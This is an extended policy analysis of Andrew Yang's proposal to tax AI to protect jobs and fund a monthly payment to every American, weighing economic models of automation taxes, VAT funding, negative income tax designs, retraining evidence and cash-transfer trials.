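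These examples assume that AI companies pass the whole tax on to employers. If they absorb half, the price employers pay rises by 1.5 percent and the tax affects about half as many tasks. If they absorb all of it, their shareholders bear the tax, and it can't save jobs by making AI more expensive because employers pay the same price as before. Yang wrote that the tax would make both workers and employers happy, but an employer who keeps people only because AI has become more expensive is paying more than before, unless a payroll tax cut makes up the difference.

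Albrecht argues that workers would end up bearing a tax on chips and data centers. Investors can put their money elsewhere, so they would build fewer data centers, and workers with less equipment would produce and earn less. This argument is reasonable for workers whom AI makes more productive, but it doesn't fit workers whose tasks AI takes over, because more AI lowers demand for their labor.

### The case against taxing an input

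The main theoretical objection comes from a theorem that the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. They showed that even a government limited to imperfect taxes should not tax the things businesses use to produce other things. It should let companies produce as cheaply as they can, then tax what people earn and buy.

Suppose a company can have a task done by AI for $40 or by a worker for $50. A 30 percent tax raises the price of AI to $52, so the company uses the worker. It spends $50 on work it could have had for $40, and the government collects nothing because the company didn't buy the AI. Without the tax, the company would have saved $10, and the government could have taxed some of that to help the worker.

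The theorem assumes that markets are competitive, that the government can tax away any pure profits, and that there are no uncorrected side effects like pollution. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) explains that the government also needs enough separate taxes to influence every relative price in the economy. That includes being able to tax two kinds of workers differently even when they earn the same income. No real government can do all of this, so the theorem works better as a warning about waste than as proof that every AI tax is a mistake.

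Korinek and Lockwood apply the theorem to AI by comparing a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Steel went into railways, bridges and machines, and a tax on it would have slowed the growth that governments needed to fund their other spending. They want to exempt businesses from token taxes for the same reason. A tax with that exemption might raise money, but it would not change any employer's choice between AI and a worker.

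Korinek and Lockwood's technical paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), is more favorable to Yang than the line about steel suggests. They say in a footnote that they study taxes as a source of revenue and do not analyze how taxes can steer behavior. But they later summarize work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who find that when redistributing income is costly, a government should discourage technologies that replace labor and encourage ones that make workers more productive. Korinek and Lockwood add that similar reasoning applies to compute and token taxes. Albrecht and Reason Foundation both quote the line about steel, but neither mentions this passage. The argument weakens once AI has made most labor nearly worthless, because steering technology toward helping workers then achieves little.

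Albrecht goes further than the theorem and suggests that the right tax on computing might be negative, meaning a subsidy, because companies that build AI teach others how to do it and make later inventions possible without collecting the full value of either. He admits that he distrusts such arguments and wouldn't know how to design the subsidy. He also compares a compute tax to a tariff on car parts, claiming that 10 percent on the parts becomes 30 percent on the finished car. A single 10 percent charge can't add more than 10 percent to the cost of a car, so his figure could be right only if the government taxed the same parts several times. A tax on AI revenue could build up in this way unless it credited companies for tax already paid, as a value-added tax does.

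In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors faster adoption of technology, Ostertag (2026) notes that forecasters expect American output per hour to grow by only 1.4 percent a year until 2035, compared with more than 3 percent in many years of the 1960s. She argues that AI could close much of the gap and that a tax would slow its spread, especially among small firms. That is true of a large tax. But a tax would save jobs and reduce productivity through the same decisions by firms not to use AI, so a tax too small to change many of those decisions would have little effect on either.

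Ostertag also says mass unemployment is very unlikely because at most 8 percent of jobs are at high risk of automation. That estimate dates from 2017, before today's language models. About 165 million Americans work, so 8 percent is 13 million jobs, close to the 14 million at the low end of Yang's forecast. Her main disagreement with Yang is that she expects most of those workers to find other jobs.

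### When a tax on automation helps

Economists have found several situations in which the theorem fails and some tax on automation makes a country better off. One is a tax system that already favors machines. In the example of the $40 task, part of the $50 that the employer would pay for a worker goes to the government. If the worker has nothing else to do and would take the job for as little as $35, AI uses up $40 of chips, electricity and engineering to save $35 worth of effort.

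In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) use a model to calculate that the best tax on automation would be 10.15 percent if Congress changed no other taxes. Companies would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than that. In the model, employment would rise by 1.14 percent, or about 1.9 million jobs in today's economy.

If the effect is proportional, their result suggests that a 3 percent tax would raise employment by about a third of 1 percent, or roughly half a million jobs. That would be significant, but Yang claimed that his tax would help preserve millions. Half a million is probably too high, because the tax in the model covers every kind of automation and applies only to tasks at which people have an advantage over machines. A token tax covers only AI and also hits uses that replace nobody. The model also uses tax rates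 from the 2010s, and Michel and others dispute its measurements of them.

Another reason for a tax is that income taxes are a blunt way to help people who lose out. Rebelo and colleagues assume that the government can see what people earn but not what they could earn. Suppose routine workers make $20 an hour and others make $50, and the government wants to top up the income of anyone who earns $40,000. A routine worker has to work 2,000 hours to earn that, but a better-paid worker can earn it in 800 and collect the same payment. This limits how generous the government can be. A tax on robots narrows the wage gap, so better-paid workers have less reason to cut their hours and the government can give routine workers more.

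In their model, people choose an occupation before they start work and can't change it. The tax helps those who chose routine jobs before robots became cheap. It ends once they retire, because the government wants later generations to learn other skills. A government would be tempted to break its promise to end the tax, since there will always be some routine workers who need help.

*Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, by Costinot and Werning, estimates the best tax from evidence on how robots affect wages at different income levels. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), an MIT article about their work, says they drew on a study of the United States from 1990 to 2007, which found that each robot added in manufacturing replaced about 3.3 workers. Even so, they arrived at a tax of only 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value, partly because the government can also reduce inequality through the income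 tax. Werning said that people who imagine a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off." The best rate may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then widens the wage gap less. Their range includes Amodei's 3 percent, but it is a percentage of the robot's value rather than of its owner's sales.

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) argues for taxing automation even if reducing inequality isn't a goal. People who lose their jobs to automation may need years to retrain and find new ones, and banks rarely lend against wages they hope to earn later, so they have to cut their spending sharply in the meantime. Companies ignore this hardship when they decide how fast to automate, so they automate too fast. A tax would slow them down while workers adjust.

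In a model that matches changes in American wages since 1980, the best tax lengthens the time it takes to complete half of the automation from 16 years to 22. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of a 0.8 percent increase in their consumption. Other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent, but the country as a whole gains 0.2 percent. These figures are a rough guide at best, because AI may spread much faster than the technologies introduced since 1980.

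| Model | Why a tax helps | Best tax on automation | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Existing taxes favor machines | 10.15% | As long as the bias does |
| Rebelo and colleagues | Income tax can't target the losers | 5.1%, then 2.2%, then 0.6%, by decade | About 30 years |
| Costinot and Werning | Robots widen gaps in wages | 1% to 3.7% | May fall as robots spread |
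| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers can't borrow | About 5%, rising to 7% | About 25 years |

The four models justify a modest tax, which shrinks over time in three of them. None justifies a rate close to what would protect a worker whose work AI can do for 90 percent less. That worker needs income or a new job, and preserving the old job would waste most of what AI could save.

Albrecht reports that Simon Johnson, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, told the Wall Street Journal that a compute tax is a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". The best argument for that view is Beraja and Zorzi's model, in which slowing automation can be beneficial even without stopping it. But compute is a poor proxy for automation, because chips are also used for tasks that displace nobody, such as weather forecasting.

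Pascual Restrepo, one of the economists behind the 10.15 percent figure, opposes a compute tax for that reason. After discussing the many uses of computing, he asked the Journal, "Why do you want to increase the cost of all of that?" His position is consistent with his 2020 paper with Acemoglu and Manera, which distinguished automation from capital in general. When they allowed the government to change the tax on capital too, the best policy was a 12.9 percent tax on automation and a slightly lower tax on capital. That policy would make machines cheaper for the work they do best and more expensive for work they do only slightly better than a person, while a compute tax would raise the price in both cases.

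### Models of AI itself

Most of this research concerns industrial robots, which mainly replaced people with below-average wages. If AI replaces better-paid office workers first, as Yang predicts, inequality can become an argument against the tax.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, reach that conclusion in a model with two groups of workers, one better at cognitive work and the other at manual work. As long as cognitive workers earn sufficiently more than manual workers, AI narrows the pay gap by holding down the higher wage. That makes redistribution easier, so the best policy is to subsidize AI. Once AI has lowered cognitive wages so far that cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs, the best policy is to tax AI and subsidize manual work and traditional machinery. A universal basic income doesn't change either result.

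By this reasoning, Yang may want to tax AI too early. Office workers still earn more than manual workers on average, so the best policy in the model would be a subsidy for now, though the turning point could come soon, according to the paper. But the model assumes everyone can find work at the going wage, so it leaves out Yang's main worry, which is people who can't find jobs, such as graduates who spend six months applying. It also doesn't calculate a tax rate.

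*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) comes closer to Yang's account of companies copying one another's layoffs. In the paper, a company that replaces workers saves on wages, but those workers then spend less, including on its competitors' products. Suppose automating a task costs ten similar companies a total of $10 in lost sales. The company that automates loses $1 and its nine rivals lose $9, so it may go ahead even if it saves only $2. A $9 tax on automating the task would raise the company's own cost to the full $10. How the government uses the revenue doesn't affect the company's decision.

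This is a good reason for a tax if the lost spending disappears, but often the savings go to shareholders or customers who spend at least part of them elsewhere. The tax also has to apply to each task a company automates, so the government would need to know how much each company had automated. Purchase records for AI services might help, but they don't show which workers a company replaced.

Faivre and Cen consider taxing companies' use of AI instead of their profits, because that use displaces workers, while a profitable company may not have replaced anyone. Taxing companies' use would protect jobs better than taxing consumers' use, as Korinek and Lockwood would.

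### Making workers cheaper instead

The government could also help people compete with AI by lowering the cost of employing them. Dropping the employer's 7.65 percent payroll tax would cut the cost of a worker who earns $100 from $107.65 to $100. That would make the worker cheaper than AI wherever AI costs between those two amounts, a range more than twice as wide as the one a 3 percent AI tax would affect. Cutting the payroll tax also wouldn't raise the price of AI, so a hospital that uses AI to read scans would pay nothing extra.

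A payroll tax cut can't close a large cost gap between workers and AI either. If a worker costs $50 for a task that AI does for $5, the government would have to pay 90 percent of the worker's cost to make the two equal. The tax cut's effect on hiring would also fade as wages adjusted.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that lower taxes on labor can do more for employment than a tax on automation. Their best combination taxes labor at 18.22 percent and capital at 26.65 percent, with no separate automation tax. It raises employment by 4.02 percent, more than three times the gain from the automation tax alone. This comes close to Yang's idea of taxing AI instead of people, except that it raises taxes on all capital. But payroll taxes fund Social Security and Medicare, so if Congress cut those taxes, it would have to replace the money. Faivre and Cen note that job losses could strain these programs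 further.

Yang favors a more targeted measure. He told Prof G Markets in April that the government could offer employers a tax break or matching payment for hiring young people out of school. He argued that they would learn on the job and become valuable. He had suggested this to policymakers, but they did not act on it.

A hiring subsidy fits the evidence better than an AI tax because the clearest harm so far is in the hiring of young workers. Companies also train too few graduates because those they train may leave for a competitor, a problem that the subsidy addresses and an AI tax does not.

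Such programs usually pay for some hiring that would have happened anyway. If an employer gets $5,000 for each of 100 graduates and would have hired 90 of them without the subsidy, each extra job costs the government $50,000. Paying only companies that increase their number of young employees would reduce the waste, though some companies would dismiss older workers to make room.

Scott Galloway raised a different objection, about age, on Prof G Markets. He asked what Yang would say to a 35-year-old single mother applying for her first job, and suggested lowering taxes on low incomes instead, which would also help most young people. Yang didn't dispute the political point and said it was one reason he prefers benefits that go to everyone. A credit for any first job in an occupation would answer the objection but cost more.

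They also disagreed about retraining. Yang said the studies he had read put the success rate of government programs between zero and 15 percent, and he described a Michigan school that collected public money for certifying laid-off factory workers and then closed. Galloway thought good apprenticeships could still work, and Yang agreed about those for plumbers and electricians.

Income support wouldn't save anyone's old job, but it could address the problem that Beraja and Zorzi identify. They calculate that the government would have to give the average displaced worker about $20,000 in wage supplements to match the benefit of their tax. Bunn and Muresiano (2026) write for the Tax Foundation, which favors low taxes on broad bases. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, they warn against a program only for people who lose jobs to AI. The United States has a similar program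 for workers displaced by trade, but few eligible people use it, partly because it is hard to prove that trade caused a layoff. Improving ordinary unemployment insurance would avoid the need for such proof, but it wouldn't reach graduates who have never had a job.

Ramzanali also lists a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers, both paid by employers. These would apply to actual job cuts, but an employer who expects to pay a fee for laying someone off has a reason not to hire that person. That could make things worse for young applicants.

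### Moving abroad

Albrecht predicts that an American compute tax would push the training of new models to Canada, the Gulf states or anywhere else with cheap power and low taxes. Ostertag adds Brazil and Mexico, and says AI companies have already begun looking abroad. But her evidence is about resistance to new data centers in the United States, so it doesn't show how companies would respond to a tax.

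If data centers moved abroad, the tax would protect hardly any jobs. American employers could rent the same models from overseas at close to the old price, and the United States would lose the construction work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* predicts tax havens and creative transfers within multinational companies unless countries cooperate.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) say in *Position* that one of the main advantages of a token tax is that it applies where customers use AI rather than where the servers are. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tests this idea by moving servers out of a simulated country until only a fifth of the computing remains. A tax on the value of AI used in the country still raises about 3.7 percent of output. Revenue from a tax on the computing itself would shrink as the servers left.

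Work could still move abroad even if the tax is based on the AI customer's location. An American bank could buy its market reports from a London firm that uses untaxed AI. A 3 percent tax would give the bank little reason to switch, since it would add only 0.27 percent to the costs of the accounting firm described earlier. A 900 percent tax would raise that firm's AI bill from $1 million to $10 million if it kept using as much AI, and its total costs by more than 80 percent. Many clients would go abroad, and the firm's employees would lose their jobs to foreign competitors instead of to AI. To prevent this, the government would have to tax the AI used to produce imported services, which it could hardly measure.

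### Competition with China

In *Tax the Bots*, one of Yang's two replies to the objection about China is that the last dollar of spending matters less than whether models can improve themselves.

This is plausible for a tax of 3 percent, which would leave American companies with 97 percent of their revenue. But companies use some of that revenue to pay for the computing needed for research on self-improving models. If better models speed up the search for still better ones, a small early lead could grow, and money spent now would matter more than Yang suggests. A small tax also saves few jobs. A government that took half or more of AI revenue to keep people employed would leave companies with far less money for research.

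He also replies that the American and Chinese industries are already separating. If American companies won't buy from Chinese providers, a tax on American AI won't make them switch. This is a fair answer to the fear of losing customers at home, but it is weaker for Chinese models that anyone can download, because a higher token tax makes running them more attractive.

The military rivalry also continues despite separate markets, because the Pentagon is concerned with how capable each country's best systems are, whoever buys them. And the two industries still compete for customers in countries outside both spheres, such as India and Brazil. A tax on American chips or electricity would raise American companies' prices there.

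## From the Freedom Dividend to a payment funded by AI

An AI tax of a few percent would save few jobs, so most people who lose their jobs to AI would depend on the other half of Yang's plan, a monthly payment to everyone. Yang has proposed such a payment since 2018, and its value has hardly changed, but he would now fund it very differently.

### The 2020 plan

Yang called the payment the Freedom Dividend because the name tested better than "universal basic income". According to Yang2020's *The Freedom Dividend, Defined*, his campaign's summary, every US citizen over 18 would have received $1,000 a month from January 2021, with or without a job. The $12,000 a year was just below the poverty line, which Yang put at $12,770 in Big Think's *Universal basic income*. He told a group of voters in WNYC's *A Game Changer* that it was "enough to be a game changer" but "not meant to be a full work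 replacement".

In Carnegie Council's interview *The Case for Universal Basic Income, with Andrew Yang* (2018), Yang argued that a universal basic income would be a dividend to citizens as the owners of the country, not a government program. His book of the same year, *The War on Normal People*, made the economic argument for it. Yang summed up that argument in February 2026 by saying that capitalism had brought many people out of poverty, but capitalism combined with AI would give nobody the result they wanted. If companies need fewer workers, less of the country's income reaches people as wages, and a dividend can make up some of the difference.

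People already on benefits would have had to choose between keeping them and taking the cash. Those who took the cash would have given up programs such as food stamps, cash welfare for families and Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are old or disabled, according to Scott Santens, a writer who campaigns for a basic income. Someone receiving $900 a month from these programs would have gained $100 by switching, while someone receiving $1,100 would have gained nothing and still paid a new tax on purchases.

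Few people would probably have lost out in this way. *Andrew Yang's UBI problem*, in The Week, cites an analysis by Max Ghenis of the UBI Center, a research group, which found that most people on benefits would end up with at least 5 percent more cash. This group included at least 85 percent of people making under $10,000.

The new tax was a value-added tax (VAT) of 10 percent, half the European average. Yang2020 promised a lower rate or none on staples and a higher one on luxuries. It predicted that the VAT would capture the value of automation in a way that income taxes would not.

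Suppose a delivery company sells $1 million of services a year, buys $400,000 of fuel and supplies, and pays $500,000 in wages, which leaves $100,000 in profit. A VAT taxes the value a company adds, which is its sales minus its purchases. This company adds $600,000, so at 10 percent it owes $60,000. It then replaces most of its workers with AI that costs $100,000, cutting its wage bill to $100,000. The company now adds $500,000 and the AI company adds $100,000, so the government still collects $60,000 in VAT, although it loses the payroll and income taxes on $400,000 of wages.

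The book's other argument for the VAT was that the biggest companies would pay the most, because they would owe it on their sales rather than their profits. OnTheIssues' *Andrew Yang Tax Reform* reprints the passage, in which Yang concedes that prices would rise slightly but expects technology to keep pushing most of them down. Consumers would therefore have borne much of the tax, but the dividend would have more than offset it for most of them. A person would have had to spend $120,000 a year on taxed goods to pay as much in VAT as the $12,000 they received.

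### Whether the money added up

The Tax Foundation estimated in 2019 that Yang's taxes would not come close to covering the payment.

| Item | Billions of 2019 dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Cost of the Freedom Dividend | −2,800 |
| 10% VAT | +952 |
| Payroll tax on earnings above the Social Security cap | +129 |
| Carbon tax of $40 a ton | +124 |
| Tax on financial transactions | +78 |
| Capital gains taxed like wages | +7 |
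| Lower spending on existing benefits | +151 |
| Revenue lost because people work less | −124 |

These figures leave a gap of almost $1.5 trillion a year. The last line reflects a prediction that the plan would raise the tax on labor income by about 8.6 percentage points. A VAT reduces what an hour's pay buys, so some people would work fewer hours, and output would eventually fall by 3 percent.

Other estimates were also unfavorable. Ghenis put the gap at $1.4 trillion, according to BIEN's *United States*, compared with a total federal deficit of just over $800 billion in 2018. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for smaller deficits, looked only at the VAT. Its *Would a 10% VAT Pay for a $1,000 per Month UBI?* estimates that a 10 percent VAT would raise about $600 billion, a fifth of the cost, on the broad tax base that the Congressional Budget Office assumed,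 and about $1.2 trillion, two-fifths of the cost, on a much broader base. Yang had claimed $800 billion. Exempting staples, as he promised, would have reduced the revenue.

Yang argued that economic growth would make the Freedom Dividend affordable. He told Big Think that people would spend the money at local businesses, which would create 2 million jobs and enlarge the consumer economy by 8 to 10 percent. But the federal government collects about a sixth of what the economy produces, so the economy would have had to grow by more than $8 trillion, or about 40 percent, to close a $1.4 trillion gap through growth alone. The growth Yang predicted would have brought in a few hundred billion dollars at most.

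The Tax Foundation suggested a version that would pay for itself, with payments of $750 a month and a 22 percent VAT, as quoted in the Center for Freedom and Prosperity's *Andrew Yang’s Dependency Dividend*. This plan would have been much less generous, since anyone who bought more than about $41,000 of taxed goods a year would have paid more than they received. The Week argued instead for keeping the full payment and raising income taxes, starting with the highest earners. It pointed out that even if the government cut nothing else, public spending would still be a smaller share of the economy in the United States than in France.

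### What Yang changed in 2026

| | 2020 campaign | 2026 remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Who is paid | Citizens over 18 | "Every American" |
| Amount | $1,000 a month | About $1,200 a month |
| Existing benefits | Keep them or take the cash | Not stated |
| Main source of money | 10% VAT on most spending | Tax on AI, with 3% of revenue as a start |
| Taxes on labor | Higher payroll tax on top earners | Lower, or none |
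| Purpose | Make up for lost jobs | Make up for lost jobs and preserve others |

Consumer prices have risen by more than a quarter since the start of 2020, so $1,200 a month now buys slightly less than $1,000 did then. The larger payment comes to $14,400 a year, which is again just below the poverty line for a single adult.

Yang's phrase "every American" may include children. If it does, two parents with two children would receive $57,600 a year, compared with $24,000 under the Freedom Dividend.

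The biggest change is the tax. A VAT treats people and AI alike, as the delivery company shows, so it would have collected money from automation without discouraging it, whereas a tax on AI gives employers a reason to keep people. Yang's 2020 platform would also have raised payroll taxes on high earners, and its VAT would have made work less rewarding for everybody, so the slogan "don't tax humans" reverses part of that platform.

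Taxing AI computing to protect jobs draws on a much smaller base than a VAT would. Santens recently calculated that a broad VAT could reach about $17.6 trillion a year in consumer spending. Four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is less than half a percent of that. Even Yang's old tax, a 10 percent VAT, would pay every citizen and permanent resident only about $458 a month, well under half of his new payment.

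The VAT also addressed a common complaint about universal payments, that rich people get them too. Scott Galloway made this complaint on Prof G Markets, saying that nobody on the call, including his co-host Ed Elson, should be getting a basic income. Under the 2020 plan, a wealthy household would have received the dividend and paid most or all of it back through the VAT on its spending. Under an AI tax, though, a surgeon with a large income who buys little AI would keep the money unless Congress also raised other taxes on high earners.

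Yang still supports paying cash to everyone. He told Galloway that in a divided country, people resent a benefit that goes to somebody else but can all see themselves in one that goes to everybody. He also doubts that the government can find the people who need help. *Radical Proposal*, Miller's article for Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, gives an example from 2021, when 89 percent of the $46.5 billion that Congress had authorized to help renters during the pandemic had not been distributed after eight months.

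The rent program is good evidence against making people apply to hundreds of new local offices, but weaker evidence for paying everyone. The Treasury sent out the 2020 stimulus checks within weeks, even though they went only to people below an income limit. It could do this because the government already had most people's tax records, and the same records could be used to pay a benefit that shrinks as income rises. Finding out who has lost a job to AI is much harder. Litan's Brookings proposal, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, would nevertheless target aid by insuring workers against disruption from AI.

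### Can one tax save jobs and pay for lost ones?

A tax on AI raises less money if it leads companies to use less AI. How much less depends on the tax rate. Suppose companies would spend $100 billion a year on AI without a tax, and each 1 percent the tax adds to the price cuts their use by 1 percent of its original level.

| Tax added to the price | AI use that remains | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | $2.9 billion |
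| 25% | 75% | $18.8 billion |
| 50% | 50% | $25 billion |
| 75% | 25% | $18.8 billion |
| 100% | None | None |

Up to 50 percent, a higher tax rate slows AI more and raises more money. Above that, a higher rate protects more jobs but raises less money for the payment. The actual turning point could be higher or lower, but the pattern would be similar. At the rates Yang has discussed, the two aims don't really conflict, because the tax does little to protect jobs or fund the payment.

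A more awkward problem is that a universal payment costs the same however many jobs the tax saves. A worker who keeps a $40,000 job still gets $14,400 a year. If the payment went only to people with low incomes, saving jobs would reduce its cost. For example, if a program guaranteed everyone an income of $35,000, preserving a million such jobs would save the government $35 billion a year, assuming the workers would otherwise have had no income. A tax meant to save jobs therefore fits better with a targeted benefit than with the universal one Yang prefers.

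Representative Casar, whose bill has the same two aims, sees an advantage in combining them. In the interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog, he says a tax on AI falls on "something that would grow as unemployment grows", so it would raise more money when more people needed it. That makes the tax a kind of insurance, since it collects money from companies that replace workers despite it. But it could raise too little, because spending on AI need not keep pace with the jobs AI eliminates. If the price of AI falls quickly, companies could replace many more people without spending more, and a tax on revenue would raise nothing extra.

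Yang's emphasis has shifted. In March, he wrote in *Tax the Bots* that preserving jobs "should be the top priority". A month later, on Hard Fork, he wanted to distribute the gains from AI as quickly and broadly as possible, which requires AI to produce large gains first.

### Topping up low incomes

Yang would accept several alternatives to a universal payment. The most ambitious is a negative income tax. On Prof G Markets, he suggested setting the threshold at perhaps $35,000 for each adult, at the poverty level, or wherever Congress wanted. The government would pay the difference to anyone who made less.

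Taken literally, this would remove the financial reward for any job that pays less than $35,000. Someone with no earnings would receive $35,000 and someone who earned $30,000 would receive $5,000, so both would have the same income. The table compares this full top-up with Yang's universal payment and with a partial top-up that pays half the difference between a person's earnings and $35,000. The amounts are total income before tax.

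| Earnings | Full top-up | Half top-up | $1,200 a month for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $35,000 | $17,500 | $14,400 |
| $15,000 | $35,000 | $25,000 | $29,400 |
| $30,000 | $35,000 | $32,500 | $44,400 |
| $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $54,400 |

Under the full top-up, each extra dollar of earnings reduces the payment by a dollar. Because wages also carry payroll tax, a person who earned $30,000 could end up about $2,300 worse off than someone who didn't work. Even a full-time job paying $40,000 would leave someone only $5,000 better off than not working, or $2.50 an hour. Employers could also exploit the top-up. If a café cut a barista's pay from $30,000 to $15,000, the government would make up the difference.

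Economists who favor a negative income tax avoid this by letting people keep part of what they earn, as in the half top-up, but then people with no earnings get much less. To guarantee $35,000 and let people keep half their earnings, the government would have to pay something to everyone who earned less than $70,000. Under Yang's universal payment, nobody loses any of the payment by working.

Yang said that a negative income tax tends to cost in "the middle hundreds of billions" of dollars a year, and that better health and less crime would recover some of the money. His estimate is probably far too low for a full top-up to $35,000. At $35,000 each, $500 billion would support only about 14 million people with no income. More than 100 million Americans aged 16 and over are neither working nor looking for work. Many of them have pensions, but a test based on each adult's own income would also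 cover students and the stay-at-home spouses of high earners. To stay near Yang's figure, Congress would have to count a couple's income together, lower the threshold or pay only part of the difference.

He would also welcome a larger child tax credit, a payment to parents through the tax system. Congress expanded the credit for 2021 to as much as $3,600 for each young child, and the expansion reduced food insecurity among parents and children, according to a December 2024 report on Fortune's *universal basic income* page. But a larger credit wouldn't help a childless 23-year-old graduate who can't find a first job, and the clearest damage from AI so far is to people of that age.

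Another alternative is a $15,000 payment for families, which Scripps News reported in August. If it were paid every year, a couple would get slightly more than half of what they would receive at $1,200 a month each. A single payment would replace about two months of a $100,000 salary. Congress would have to decide between yearly and one-time payment before anyone could compare this proposal with the others.

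### Retraining

On Prof G Markets, Yang argued against retraining partly because he puts its success rate at zero to 15 percent. He also thinks AI is improving too fast for retraining to keep up. He joked that, now that he is past 50, a good month is one in which he doesn't get dumber or slower, while AI doubles in power. By the time a worker has spent two years learning a new skill, AI may have learned it too.

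Evaluations of these programs usually compare trainees' earnings with those of similar people who didn't get the training, and the results vary widely. A success rate is a poor way to judge the programs because some trainees would have found work anyway, and others take good jobs in fields they didn't train for.

Some studies of job training support Yang. In the early 2010s, the Labor Department ran an experiment in 28 areas, offering some job seekers money for training and others only help from a career counselor. After 30 months, the offer of training had made no detectable difference to earnings. In 2018, the economist Benjamin Hyman found better results for the federal program that retrains workers displaced by trade. He compared applicants whose cases happened to go to lenient officials with those whose cases went to strict ones, and found that the program raised earnings by about $50,000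 in total over ten years, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period.

The strongest results come from programs that screen applicants, train them for a particular industry and work closely with employers. In 2022, Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of four such programs and found that they raised earnings by more than 10 percent, and by around a third in the best cases. Yang is right to expect little from ordinary retraining, but his range leaves out these more effective programs.

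His point about the moving target may be stronger. Per Scholas, one of the most successful of these programs, trains people for entry-level jobs in information technology, and AI is now good at much of that work. Kaitlin Cort, a software engineer who has taught there, says that students she has mentored over the last few years have struggled to find any job. Evaluations from the 2010s can't show whether the same training would still help trainees.

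*Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from the office of Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, collects statements in support of a September bill that would use money from the AI industry for job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. The paid work resembles the apprenticeships that Yang supports for electricians and plumbers. Casar, who compares training by itself to "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic", is closer to Yang on that point.

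### Guaranteed jobs and the purpose of work

Casar would rather create jobs than send checks. Bernie Sanders held the same view when he and Yang were both running for president, and Yang told Hard Fork that they argued about it. By Yang's account, Sanders didn't want a basic income and thought the government should guarantee everyone a job, and Yang asked him whether he wanted to hand out gray overalls and pickaxes too.

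The joke reflects a disagreement about who should decide what people do when employers no longer need them. Yang's main question is how millions of people can have the structure and purpose of a job as their labor becomes less relevant. Either the government can provide these, or people who are given money can create them for themselves by starting businesses, nonprofits or sewing clubs. He thinks government jobs would be paternalistic and dehumanizing.

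He gave a good example of the second route in February, though he meant it as a warning. A friend who lost his job began volunteering for a local nonprofit, which might now pay him to run its computer systems for 80 percent less than he used to make. If the friend had earned $100,000, the new job would pay $20,000. With another $14,400 a year, he could perhaps afford to take it.

Hard Fork's hosts doubted that most people would manage so well. They suggested that people who had lost the belonging and meaning their jobs gave them might remain unhappy with AI companies even after the checks arrived. Yang agreed, but his answer relies on people to build something to replace the job. That will be easier for people with savings, skills and friends in local organizations than for people who have just lost all three. *The War on Normal People* offered more help with this than his recent remarks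 do, because it included a plan for timebanking, a system of swapping favors that he was still promoting in 2025.

The evidence on guaranteed jobs is more favorable than Yang's joke suggests. In 2020, the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl began offering a job to every long-term unemployed resident. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants had higher incomes and gained social contact, daily structure and a sense of shared purpose. Participation was voluntary, and the town tailored many of the jobs to the participants. But the program served only a few dozen people in one small town, and finding useful work for them is much easier than finding it for the 14 million office workers at the low end of Yang's forecast.

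Sanders has since moved toward Yang and now also supports sending everyone cash. Sanders's AI fund would pay people about $1,000 a year through a 5 percent annual dividend, according to UPI (2026). Yang wants to pay more than fourteen times as much.

### What cash trials have found

The American trial closest to the Freedom Dividend began in late 2020. OpenResearch, a nonprofit backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recruited 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. It chose 1,000 of them at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000, the control group, received $50 a month.

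Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported the effects on work in 2024. People who received $1,000 were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job or be looking for one, and they worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Excluding the payments, they earned about $1,500 a year less than the comparison group. They received $11,400 a year more in payments than that group, so their other income fell by about 13 cents for each extra dollar. People did not leave work in large numbers, but a similar drop across the country would reduce tax revenue.

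The researchers also looked at whether recipients used the money as Yang hopes people will. Recipients showed more interest in starting a business, but there was little sign that they moved into better jobs. They spent most of the time they gained on leisure, which includes seeing friends and watching television. A companion paper on health found that recipients felt less stress and had more secure access to food in the first year, but these gains faded. They used more medical care, but their physical health did not measurably improve.

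Yang also told Hard Fork that monthly payments labeled as the gains of AI would improve Americans' attitude to it "very, very quickly". A later paper from the same trial found that three years of payments had little effect on people's political participation or views. The money came with no message about AI, so this isn't a direct test of Yang's claim, but it suggests that attitudes may improve more slowly than he expects.

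In Germany, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid €1,200 a month from 2021 to 2024 to 122 people who lived alone and had low to middle incomes. They kept working about 40 hours a week, as much as the comparison group, and they saved more and were more satisfied with their lives. With so few recipients, the trial could have missed a drop in work as small as the American one.

In a 2017–2018 experiment, Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month and let them keep the money if they found work. In the second year, they worked about six days more than other unemployed people. Ordinary benefits shrink when a person takes a job, so the Finnish payment increased the reward for working. A full top-up to $35,000 would reduce that reward, because the payment would fall by a dollar for every dollar a person earned up to that amount.

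None of these trials involved people replaced by AI. Two American nonprofits, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, have set up a program for such workers called the AI Dividend. It is meant to pay 25 to 50 of them $1,000 a month for a year, with no conditions. The first $300,000 is enough for 25 people, and the organizers want AI companies to fund a larger version. In a group of 50, a 10-percentage-point difference in how many people find work is only five people, which chance alone could easily produce.

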